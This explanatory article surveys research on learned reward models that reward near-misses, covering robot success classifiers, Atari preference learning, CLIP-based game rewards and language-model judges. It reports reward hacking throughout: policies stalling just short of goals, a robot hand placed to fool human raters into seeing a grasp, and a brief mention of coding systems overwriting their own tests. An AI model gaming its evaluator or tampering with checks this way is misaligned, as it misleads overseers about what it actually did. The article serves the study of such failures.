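# Learned reward models that reward near-misses

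## What a reward model is and what counts as a near-miss

Reinforcement learning is a way of training an AI system by trial and score. The system makes an attempt, a number rates the attempt, and training shifts the system's behaviour towards whatever earned high numbers. The number is the reward, and the system in training is the policy. A policy may choose a robot's next movement, a move in a video game or the next word of an answer. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, give the usual formal statement: a policy maps states to actions, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

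r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the subscript counts the steps of an attempt and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Robotics projects often give just one reward for the whole attempt, at its end.

That sum contains no description of the task. A designer who wants a drawer open can convey that to the policy only through the rewards, which someone or something has to produce.

### Why a model often supplies the reward

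A chess program can take its reward from the result of the game, but few tasks provide a reward so easily. Engineers can write a reward formula instead, though Lee and colleagues describe such formulas in robotics as brittle and the product of long trial and error. People can also rate every attempt, but that takes a lot of labour.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a way to train a policy with a small amount of human judgement. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip closer to a backflip. A model trained on these choices scored the policy's practice. The policy learned the movement from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour to make, and about 70 hours of simulated practice. OpenAI's staff also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip.

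The model that does the scoring is the reward model. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, explain how it learns. A neural network gives every frame of a clip a score, and the scores of a clip add up to a total S. The method assumes that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

e^S₁ / (e^S₁ + e^S₂)

so equal totals mean a coin flip, and a lead of 2 means a preference 88% of the time. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices people actually made. The policy then practises against the scores, people compare clips of its new behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

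Language models are trained in much the same way. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. Other projects skip the preferences and use a second language model, called a judge, to decide whether an answer is correct. In robotics, the reward model may be a success classifier, which outputs only whether the robot achieved the task, or it may score progress, for example from 1 to 5. "Verifier" is the broad term for any program or model that decides whether to accept an answer or outcome.

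### Reward hacking and overoptimization

Lambert calls the learned reward "at best a proxy objective". It stands in for the ground truth, the measurement of success that the designer cares about. The two can differ, and when this lets the policy collect high reward without doing the intended task, the general name for it is reward hacking.

Overoptimization is the same problem shown as a curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and optimised policies against proxy models of it. The paper plotted scores against the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, a measure of how differently the two distribute their choices. The gold score at first rose with the square root of this divergence. Beyond some point it stalled or fell, even though optimisation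 was still raising the proxy score.

How soon that point comes depends on how much the proxy has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. More data therefore leaves room for more optimisation, but that room grows slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 40%. However, these curves average over everything a policy does, so they don't show which wrong outputs earn the undeserved reward.

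### Counting a reward model's errors

A false positive is a failure that the reward model scores as a success, or rewards well above other failures. A false negative is a success that it scores as a failure. In a false negative shown by Lee and colleagues, a robot pulled a drawer open as instructed, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for robotics, gave the attempt 2 out of 5.

Measuring a reward model's accuracy requires a cut-off score to separate predicted successes from predicted failures. AUROC needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. At 0.5 the model does no better than chance, and at 1.0 every success outranks every failure. AUROC still depends on which failures are in the test set, and a high value is easy to get if most of them show a robot that never touched anything.

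### Four kinds of near-miss

A near-miss is an outcome that fails the task but has most of the features that the reward model can detect in a success. Whether a failure counts as a near-miss therefore depends on the grader, since one grader may easily detect a failure that another cannot. Some false positives are not near-misses. For example, language-model judges sometimes approve a response consisting of a single colon, which does not resemble a solution.

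Some near-misses are unfinished tasks. In a test by Lee and colleagues, a robot had to pick up a toy monkey and move it onto a yellow towel. In the last frame the gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored the attempt 5 out of 5. The toy, towel and gripper were all where one would expect them near the end of a successful attempt.

The robot may also perform the right action on the wrong object. In *CriticHack* (2026), by Luo, Xu and colleagues, a robot was told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but opened the upper one. Robometer, a reward model that scores robot videos, rated this as highly as an attempt that opened the middle drawer.

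A failed outcome can look successful from the camera's angle. OpenAI found that a robot meant to grasp an object had instead put its hand between the object and the camera, which made it look as if it were grasping the object. The people comparing clips were fooled, and the reward model learned from their choices. OpenAI then added thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth. Looking more carefully at the original images might not have helped, because they contained so little information about distance.

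In written work, a near-miss is an argument with one wrong step. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models on school arithmetic, with a larger one as judge. One problem asked how many pictures three children drew. The answer correctly gave their individual totals as 5, 8 and 28, but gave the sum as 31 instead of 41. The judge accepted it with a score of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge had no reference answer, and Wang writes that such a judge "scores plausibility, not correctness".

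### Partial credit, tampering and noise

Some rewards for incomplete tasks are deliberate partial credit, which can speed up learning. The scale that Lee and colleagues use gives a 4 to a final state that is "correct in region and intent" but misses one minor requirement, and a 3 to good progress with a major requirement missing. The 5 for the hovering monkey was an error, though a 3 or a 4 would have been appropriate.

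Tampering differs from a near-miss because it requires access that lets the policy alter the verifier or its surroundings. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, lists such access as one of four points where errors enter training. A coding system that overwrites its own tests is tampering, and locking the test files stops it. A near-miss needs no such access, because the grader runs as built and still reaches the wrong verdict.

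*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) divides noise into random and systematic errors. An error is random if, among answers that are equally right or equally wrong, it doesn't depend on the question or on what the answer contains. A systematic error depends on the question and the answer, for example on whether the answer is close to the correct number.

Suppose a verifier accepts a random 20% of wrong answers and rejects a random 10% of right ones, giving a reward of 1 for each answer it accepts and 0 for the rest. The average reward is then 0.2 for a wrong answer and 0.9 for a right one. No kind of wrong answer gets a higher average reward than another, so the errors don't teach the policy to favor any of them. Right answers still get 0.7 more than wrong ones on average, compared with 1 under a perfect verifier. Gupta and Joshi write this gap as J = 1 − ρ⁺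 − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ is the false-positive rate and ρ⁻ is the false-negative rate. Widely used training methods such as GRPO sample a group of answers to the same question, often eight, and compare each answer's reward with the group's average. This cancels the constant 0.2 and leaves a weaker push toward right answers. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, though they also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or when a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point.

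If a verifier accepts wrong answers only when they are close, a close answer earns 1 and a wild one earns 0, so the policy can learn to be close. Egashira and colleagues tested this on sums of decimals such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with a verifier that also accepted answers within a set relative error. By about step 50 of training, the false-positive rate had climbed to nearly 1. Almost every answer in a group then earned the same reward, so comparing answers within a group gave the policy little to learn from, and accuracy stalled below the level reached with an exact verifier. In the same set-up, moderate random errors only delayed training. The experiment is also evidence against judging verifiers by their error rate alone. When the verifier accepted close answers on only one side of the correct number, it made fewer errors at the start, but the outcome was worse.

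In an intermediate case, the errors are fixed but follow no pattern. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, built a grader that rewarded a wrong answer whenever a number computed by scrambling the text of the question and answer fell in a certain 35% of values. The same wrong answer to the same question therefore always got the same verdict. After training, the grader rewarded 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions, but only 35–36% on new ones, the rate expected by chance. The policy had memorised individual answers that happened to be rewarded. Errors that covered a whole kind of question did carry over to new questions. One judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and after training the policy refused 98% of the new questions of this kind whose answers it had known. Near-misses share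 recognisable features, which is a reason to expect that a policy rewarded for them will also produce them on new questions.

Training can reinforce an error only after the policy produces it. For each flaw, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied how often a policy showed it before training by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of their main runs in which exploitation occurred, the flaw with the highest product was the first to spread. The judge's error rate alone identified that flaw in six of those runs. Their flaws were degenerate answers, which the policy almost never wrote until the experimenters planted them, whereas a half-competent policy produces near-misses all the time on its own.

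### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. A reward model pays 1 for a success, 0.8 for a near-miss and 0 for any other failure. Two policies attempt the task:

| Outcome | Reward | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | 50% | 5% |
| Near-miss | 0.8 | 0% | 90% |
| Other failure | 0 | 50% | 5% |
| Average reward | | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Suppose a success gets a reward of 1 and a near-miss gets x. Policy A succeeds 50% of the time and otherwise gets nothing, so its expected reward is 0.50. Policy B succeeds 5% of the time and produces a near-miss 90% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.05 + 0.9x. If x is above 0.5, B has the higher expected reward and training selects for it, even though A does the job ten times as often. This holds whether x is an error or partial credit that a designer chose on purpose.

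With a cut-off of 0.5, the reward model correctly classifies 95 of 100 attempts in a test set of 50 successes, 45 plain failures and 5 near-misses. Its AUROC is a perfect 1.0 because every success outscores every failure. But with the same cut-off, it is right on only 10% of policy B's own attempts, because 90 in 100 of them are near-misses. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 and giving a reward of 1 above it and 0 below would fix the problem in this invented example. With a real reward model, no cut-off can fully separate successes from near-misses if their scores overlap, as they may and as they did for the drawers.

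Whether training produces something like policy B depends on the starting policy. Luo and colleagues use the standard result that, under a KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each outcome's starting frequency by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. An outcome therefore becomes more common when it scores above the attempts it competes with, even if successes score higher. With β = 0.2 and a starting policy that produces 10% successes, 10% near-misses and 80% other failures, successes rise to 70% and near-misses to 26%, so a developer who watches only the success rate would see a large improvement. If the policy instead starts with 0.1% successes and 10% near-misses, it ends with 2% successes and 84% near-misses.

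In theory, a small enough β would make the second policy favor successes, whatever policy it started from, because a success scores 1 and a near-miss 0.8. But real training learns from samples. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain a success, and in the other groups the near-miss is the highest-scoring attempt.

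## Atari games scored by a model of human preferences

Atari games are useful for testing reward models because every game already keeps a score. Researchers can hide the score from the policy, train it on a reward model instead, and then use the score as ground truth. Christiano, Leike and colleagues did this with seven games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the paper behind OpenAI's backflip experiment. Earlier projects had learned rewards from human judgements, but on much simpler tasks.

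### Learning a reward from two-second clips

Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score area of the screen so that neither the policy nor the reward model could read it. Training began with contractors comparing 500 pairs of clips of an untrained policy's play. Each clip lasted 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds, and the contractors had already played the game for five minutes. For each pair, they picked the clip in which "better things happen", called a tie or answered that they couldn't tell, in which case the software discarded the pair. Their instructions were to consider only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the player had got there. In Pong, a simple table tennis game, it was good to knock the ball past the opponent's paddle and bad to let it past one's own.

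The reward model was a small image-processing network that took the last four frames as input and produced one number. Christiano and colleagues trained three of these networks on different random samples of the comparisons and averaged their outputs. They assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answered at random, since people make some mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

From then on, the policy practiced, the contractors made comparisons and the reward model trained, all at the same time. The software mostly chose pairs on which the three networks disagreed, and it asked for comparisons less often as training went on. People made 5,500 comparisons over 50 million steps of play, so they judged less than 1% of what the policy did. Each answer usually took 3 to 5 seconds, so one game took about five hours of human time.

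In parallel runs, a program called a synthetic oracle answered the comparisons by checking which clip had scored more points. With 3,300 of these answers, the policies for Pong and the shooting game BeamRider matched or came close to policies trained on the score. Human answers did worse in Q*bert, where the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the racing game Enduro, human answers worked better than the score. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, and this partial credit helped the policy learn to pass cars, which it would rarely have discovered how to do by chance.

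### Endless rallies in Pong

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. In one variant, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the resulting policies performed poorly. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

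Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the change in the policy's behaviour during training. The early comparisons covered only some of the situations that the policy later reached, so the reward model captured only part of the true reward. Mistaken labels can't be the cause, because in these runs the oracle answered every comparison from the true score. Christiano and colleagues don't explain why scoring was the missing part, but a likely reason is that the early clips contained many lost points and hardly any won ones, since an untrained Pong player loses nearly every point.

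Suppose the reward model gives −1 for a lost point and, for lack of examples, 0 for a won point. An endless rally also earns 0, so the policy gains nothing by winning the point. Winning would even be slightly worse, because the next serve brings a new risk of −1. The endless rally is a near-miss because almost any two-second clip of it looks like competent Pong.

### Adding demonstrations

In some games, an untrained policy never does anything worth comparing. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key, and most pairs of clips from random play contain no points. Ibarz and colleagues therefore added demonstrations by an expert game tester, with three to nine recorded episodes per game. They used nine games: Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

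The policy first learned to imitate the demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues then trained the reward model on the first 500 comparisons, which used clips of the policy's play. After more practice on the demonstrations, now with rewards from the model, the policy began 500 rounds of play, each 100,000 steps long. The reward model stayed fixed during a round and learned from new comparisons between rounds. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, and in most runs an oracle answered them. Some runs added automatic comparisons, which paired a demonstration clip with a clip of the policy's early play and always labeled the demonstration clip as the better one.

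Learning from both demonstrations and human comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and in Pong and Enduro the policy outplayed the human demonstrator. Comparisons alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye.

### Training against a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues then tested the reward models from these runs. For each game they took the reward model from the best run, stopped updating it, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than the original policy in any game, even though it had a fully trained reward model from the beginning, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the runs plotted for these three games, the predicted reward rose sharply while the true score plummeted.

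*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes what the policies did in two of the games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the policy climbed to the top rung of the ladder and stayed there instead of going on to the key. In Private Eye, it paced left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped towards the suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues conclude that the reward model probably rewarded "almost catching the suspect", though they infer this from the behaviour and don't compare the rewards for a missed jump and a catch. For Hero, Ibarz and colleagues report the fall in score but don't describe the behaviour that caused it.

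### Why stopping short earned more

Ibarz and colleagues point to timing as one weakness of their reward models, which generally agreed with the game score over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25. A comparison applies to a whole clip, so it doesn't show which frame earned the points. The reward model may therefore give some of the reward to the frames just before the success.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching the key should earn 1, but the reward model spreads this over the last five frames, at 0.2 each. A policy that takes the key still gets a total of 1, but one that stops a frame short can collect 0.2 on every step, or 5 over a 25-step clip. With the discount factor that Ibarz and colleagues used, γ = 0.99, waiting there forever gives a discounted return of 0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20.

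A single comparison could expose this error, but nobody makes that comparison once the reward model is frozen. If one clip shows the policy waiting and the other shows it taking the key, the reward totals are 5 and 1, and the preference formula gives the second clip only a 2% chance of being preferred. An oracle would always prefer the second clip, and training on that answer would sharply correct the reward model.

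Marklund and colleagues offer another explanation. A person comparing clips may prefer one because it seems to be leading to success. The usual method treats preferences as depending only on what happens within the clip, so it counts the expected success as reward already received. Even a small error of this kind can matter. In one of their examples, the reward model gives a halfway point one-twentieth of the reward for the goal. The policy can stay at the halfway point indefinitely, but after reaching the goal it has to start again. If M is the reward for the goal and a full round takes L steps, repeated success yields 1.05M / L per step, while waiting halfway yields 0.05M. Waiting therefore gives more reward whenever a round takes more than 21 steps.

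This explanation fits the runs with human annotators better than those in which an oracle compared clips by the points scored in them, although the automatic preference for demonstrations could have had a similar effect in the oracle runs. Ibarz and colleagues found that their annotators preferred clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in particular directions. These preferences didn't help exploration and instead created "reward pits", where the policy got stuck repeating useless behaviour.

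### What continuing feedback can correct

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen. If comparisons continue, a behaviour that exploits the reward model becomes common in the policy's play, so it appears in the clips and loses to clips with more points, which corrects the reward model. Even then, the score sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors.

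Later experiments suggest why a reward model can train one policy well and then fail with another. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, repeated the frozen-reward test with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They varied how long the first policy trained between rounds of comparisons while keeping the number of comparisons the same. Longer training improved the first policy, but new policies trained on its frozen reward model did worse. With the longest training, most of the compared clips showed good running, so McKinney and colleagues suspect the reward model had too little information about poor running to guide an untrained policy.

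In a simpler two-room world, McKinney and colleagues found that reward models sometimes gave high rewards to places the comparisons had barely covered. Averaging five reward models prevented the failures there, but the researchers caution that the failures in Atari may have a different cause.

The Atari results are good evidence for continuing to collect comparisons while the policy trains, at least when the comparisons are accurate. But in most of these runs the comparisons came from an oracle with access to the true score, so misleading appearances could not affect them. People were fooled by a simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object, even though they were still giving feedback as the policy trained. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells this case.

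People can also see a clip clearly and still reward the wrong thing. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments with Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The policy sometimes let the ball go past to get an easy hit after the restart, even though the annotators were giving feedback throughout. Ibarz and colleagues treat this as a mismatch between the annotators' goal and the game's, so it doesn't contradict their finding about frozen feedback. The outcome was still a failure for anyone who wanted the policy to win.

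Even when an oracle keeps supplying comparisons during training, each one records only which clip is better, not by how much, so a lead of 1 point and a lead of 90 produce the same label. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the comparisons did not show how much more it was worth to bring divers to the surface than to shoot enemies. The penalty for the end of a game was also too small, and the policy never learned to surface. It scored about 500 points, while a policy trained on the true score, which received far more information, scored 12,400.

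Feedback also has to arrive fast enough. In the Ibarz experiments, human labels came in about every six hours, or every 12 rounds, and the policy took 1.2 million steps in between. The number of comparisons fell from roughly 50 per round at the start to about 5 at the end. At the final rate, a behaviour that took up 1% of the policy's play would appear in about one comparison in 50, or once every ten rounds. The labels were enough to catch an exploit that had taken over the policy, but a rare one could have gone unnoticed for a long time.

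In a game, such delays do little harm because the software can start again. Outside simulation, some mistakes are too serious to make even once, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that feedback on a policy's behaviour comes only after the policy has acted. It also lists tasks whose results people can't readily judge, such as those involving machine code or the introduction of a new gene into an ecosystem. For these tasks it proposes training other AI systems to help with the evaluation, but leaves open whether their errors would accumulate.

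## Game agents rewarded for matching an instruction

In the Atari experiments, the reward model learned the task from thousands of comparisons. A vision-language model, which learns from images or videos paired with text, can provide a reward without them. A designer describes the task in words, and the model scores how well the policy's behaviour matches the description. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested such rewards in three games. Policies trained on them often did worse than policies that received a bonus only for reaching unfamiliar situations.

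### How similarity becomes a reward

CLIP, a widely used vision-language model from OpenAI, contains two networks. One turns an image into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training on captioned images makes the vectors of an image and its own caption point in similar directions, and pushes the vectors of mismatched pairs apart. Cosine similarity measures how well two vectors a and b line up:

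cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96.

The reward comes from scoring gameplay against an instruction instead of an image against a caption. Huang and colleagues gave each policy a walkthrough, a fixed list of instructions such as "climb down the middle ladder" and "jump to grab the key". At every step, their software compared the play with the current instruction and added the scaled similarity to the game's own reward. Once the similarity rewards for an instruction added up to 2, the software moved to the next one.

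This procedure doesn't check whether the policy has carried out the instruction. A policy that scores 0.5 at every step reaches a total of 2 after four steps, and the software then moves on.

The experiments used two reward models built on CLIP. Pixl2R uses only the latest frame, while ELLM- uses the change in the scene over a stretch of play. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned both on expert play paired with text, using 80,000 pairs for Crafter and Minigrid and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. In the Minigrid task, the policy has to find and touch several objects in the right order.

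### Wrong end states and missing steps

Huang and colleagues identify two causes of false positives. One, which they call "state entanglement", is that similar wording can describe very different outcomes. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share almost every word, so a policy that takes the wrong pill may still get a high similarity score.

They call the other "composition insensitivity", meaning the score barely depends on whether all the steps are done and in the right order. Given the instruction "pick up a tool, then fix a machine", a policy can earn the reward by picking up the tool and leaving the machine broken. Given "turn off the machinery, then perform maintenance", it may earn the reward for doing the maintenance first, which would be dangerous.

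CLIP's training probably contributes to both problems. The model learns to match a picture with its caption among unrelated captions, which mostly requires recognising what is in the picture. It rarely has to choose between two captions that differ only in the order of events.

The pills and the machinery are only illustrations, but Huang and colleagues also tested the reward models on altered pairs of play and text. They ran the play backwards or negated the instruction ("do not do" the task). They also joined two tasks, then swapped their order or cut one of them, in either the play or the text. The altered pairs still got high scores in all three games. Some of these tests are more convincing than others. If the play shows both tasks and the text asks only for the first, the policy has done what the text asks, so a high score is not clearly wrong. But a reversed clip of a climb down a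 ladder shows a climb up, so it should not score highly against an instruction to climb down.

Training on such examples did not solve the problem. Huang and colleagues had already used similar altered pairs as hard negatives, which are failures chosen because they closely resemble success. On test pairs from Crafter, both reward models had a precision of about 0.98, so only about 2% of the pairs they accepted were wrong. Policies trained on the models' rewards still did badly. Huang and colleagues explain that false positives are common in the situations a policy reaches during training, which are unlike those in the expert data.

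### What the policies learned

In Montezuma's Revenge, the policies received rewards across large parts of the map, including for falling off cliffs. They tended to repeat easy actions that earned a reward, such as moving in one direction, and neglected actions that needed good timing. In Minigrid, the reward model also produced many false negatives. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because Minigrid's abstract shapes look too different from the images CLIP was trained on.

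The next table compares the resulting policies. The score is a geometric average of success rates across subtasks, so a policy can't get a high score by mastering just one. All the policies also received the game's own reward, which was very sparse. The novelty bonus comes from a method called DEIR.

| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
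| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and novelty | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and novelty | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

Minigrid provides the clearest evidence of harm. Policies trained with either similarity reward did worse than those trained with no added reward, and adding either one to the novelty bonus removed much of the bonus's benefit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the scores are too close together to show much, and no policy solved the game.

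The instructions may also explain the Crafter results. The walkthrough led towards mining a diamond and didn't cover emergencies such as a zombie attack. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these fixed instructions held the policies back, so even a perfect reward model might have done poorly with them.

### A Minecraft agent that looked at the sky

Sometimes a similarity reward favours behaviour that doesn't resemble the task. MineCLIP is a vision-language model trained on narrated YouTube videos of Minecraft. Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, used its scores as rewards to train policies to hunt a chicken. The policies tended to keep looking at the sky, and their success rate was 0.0%.

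This is a false positive but not a near-miss, because a view of the sky has almost nothing in common with a successful hunt. Jiang and colleagues blame the training videos, in which the narrator often talks about something that isn't on the screen. They trained the same kind of model on 640,000 clips selected for a better match between speech and picture. Policies trained on this model's scores succeeded in 15.3% of hunts.

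In a case closer to a near-miss, MineCLIP also gave similarly high rewards whenever the target animal was in view, so a policy gained little by approaching it. Jiang and colleagues therefore built CLIP4MC, which uses the animal's apparent size as a rough measure of progress. When the animal in a training clip looked small, they swapped the clip, with a probability of up to 50%, for one that didn't match the text. This taught the model to give lower scores to distant animals. The success rate rose to 26.1% for chickens. For cows, it was 39.8%, compared with 11.6% under MineCLIP.

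Apparent size is still only a proxy, since a policy can stand beside a chicken without attacking it. Where the game had its own reward for completing the task, the policies received that too, which gave them an incentive to finish the hunt.

### Comparing false positives with false negatives

Huang and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm than false negatives. They count any reward for an unfulfilled instruction as a false positive, so their definition includes deliberate partial credit.

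To test the claim, they built an artificial reward model with access to the true state of the game. One version left out the reward at x% of the states where the policy should have received it. Another kept all the correct rewards but added a one-off reward of 0.1 at places covering x% of the map. The added rewards lowered the final score more than the missing rewards did. But the two versions don't contain equal numbers of errors, because x% of the whole map includes many more places than x% of a few goal states.

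A separate experiment covered three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. A "perfect" reward model rewarded each instruction only when the policy had completed it and all the earlier ones. A "nearby" version gave small rewards within a certain distance of each target, so a policy could collect a reward while falling past the target. An "any order" version rewarded later instructions even if the policy had skipped earlier ones. The novelty bonus here came from a method called RND. In the table, a higher learning score means the policy collected more reward during training.

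| Added reward | Learning score | Reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| Novelty | 0.550 | 100% |
| Perfect | 0.287 | 100% |
| Novelty and perfect | 0.608 | 100% |
| Novelty and nearby | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Novelty and any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

When the policy could earn rewards in any order, it kept trying to follow the last instruction, "walk left to the door", without first getting the key that opens the door. Completing every step would still have earned the highest total reward, but most of the policies never did so.

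Huang and colleagues treat the novelty-only policy as a case where every instruction reward is a false negative. This policy did better than the policies with false positives, which supports their claim. But the novelty bonus drove that policy's exploration. Without the bonus, the policy that received no instruction rewards never reached the exit, while the policy with perfect instruction rewards always did. Missing rewards were therefore harmless only when something else guided the policy to the goal.

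### The argument from overestimated value

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, which treats the reward model as an estimate of how much reward a policy can still expect from its current position. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 and each step away from it multiplies the value by 0.99. A position 20 steps from the goal is then worth 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. But if the policy only seems to have completed an instruction, it will have to go back and do it properly, which might make the real distance 60 steps. The position is then worth only 0.55, so the false positive overestimates it by 0.27.

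The argument uses an existing upper limit on the loss that comes from training with such estimates:

loss from the estimates ≤ c × (A + B)

Here c is a constant. A is the total amount by which h falls below the true value along the best policy's route. B is the total amount by which h exceeds the best value attainable under the altered rewards, measured along the route of the policy in training. False negatives increase A, but the best route stays the same throughout training. False positives increase B and also lead the policy toward the overestimated positions, which can increase B further.

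This feedback loop is a plausible explanation for the cliffs and the locked door, but it is weaker as a proof, because a higher upper limit on the loss does not mean a higher actual loss. The argument also needs h to be "pessimistic", meaning that no position has a higher estimate than the estimates one step ahead can justify. A false negative can violate this condition too. If a position correctly has a value of 0.8 but the next position on the only route to the goal wrongly gets 0, the 0.8 appears too high.

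Another assumption is that definite end states can show whether the policy has fulfilled an instruction. This assumption fits poorly with instructions about how to do something. The paper's appendix still includes an earlier proof about the speed of learning, which Huang and colleagues withdrew after a reviewer found problems with it.

### Randomly flipped rewards and other evidence

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, compared the effects of false-positive and false-negative rewards on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in space. They randomly turned some negative rewards positive in one set of runs, and some positive rewards negative in another. The arm still learned with a very high false-negative rate, but its performance fell sharply as the false-positive rate rose. Lin and colleagues reason that a policy can miss the reward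 at some goal positions and still learn from the others, whereas a false positive encourages it to return to the wrong place.

Their result may also depend on how rare success is. Suppose the arm is at its goal in 5 of every 100 steps. A 20% false-negative rate then removes one correct reward, while a 20% false-positive rate adds 19 undeserved ones. Both rates shrink the gap in average reward between success and failure by the same amount, but the false positives add far more noise. The flips were random, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the errors favor near-misses.

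Lin and colleagues then designed a reward with no false positives. It was positive only if the camera image exactly matched an image of the goal, which almost never happens with real images. To make this workable, they relabeled attempts afterward as if the position the robot had reached had been its goal. The policies did nearly as well as ones trained on the true state, but a robot that had to push a rope into shape learned only after they also filtered out likely false negatives.

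False negatives can seriously harm training in other settings. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) found that they significantly impeded policies learning to follow instructions. In adversarial imitation learning, the reward model learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the policy's, so it can mark the policy's successes as failures. Language-model judges can also reject a whole kind of correct answer and teach the policy to avoid it.

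Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied false positives and false negatives in the verifiers used to train language models to write code. They caution that their test with unequal error rates can't show which error is worse. It applied the same random decision to every answer in a group, so swapping the two rates left the training signal unchanged, apart from penalties for bad formatting. They also trained one policy with a small language-model judge and one with a larger judge. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs, but the programs the small judge accepted were less often correct. The policy trained with the small judge reached a best score of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for the other. The gap is consistent with harm from false positives, but each judge had only one run, and the judges differed in other ways.

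Huang and colleagues concede that their tasks may exaggerate the harm. They chose long tasks with extremely sparse rewards, and accept that rewarding partly correct behaviour can sometimes help exploration. Partial credit did help in the racing game Enduro. The case against false positives is strongest when a policy can collect the undeserved reward easily and repeatedly, and has another way to discover real successes.

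### BiMI

Huang and colleagues designed a replacement reward, BiMI, short for "binary mutual information". For an instruction l and a stretch of play τ, the reward is

r = max(1[p(l | τ) ≥ q] − p(l), 0)

where p(l | τ) is the similarity score and q is a threshold. The bracket equals 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. After one such reward, the software moves on to the next instruction, so the policy can't keep collecting rewards for the same one.

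Huang and colleagues set the threshold using a calibration set of play that matches its instruction, so that the reward model should recognise at least 90% of such cases. (Their printed pseudocode seems to use the wrong end of the range and would recognise only about 10%, but the measured rates of 95–98% fit the description.) This limits false negatives but can't guarantee a low false-positive rate, because the set contains no failures and a near-miss may score as highly as a success.

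The term p(l) lowers rewards that come too often. It is the share of steps in the previous round of play at which the reward model classified the instruction as fulfilled. The reward is 0.95 if that share is 5% and 0.40 if it is 60%.

The next table shows what BiMI did for Pixl2R.

| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| With threshold and single reward | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
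| With full BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| With full BiMI and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
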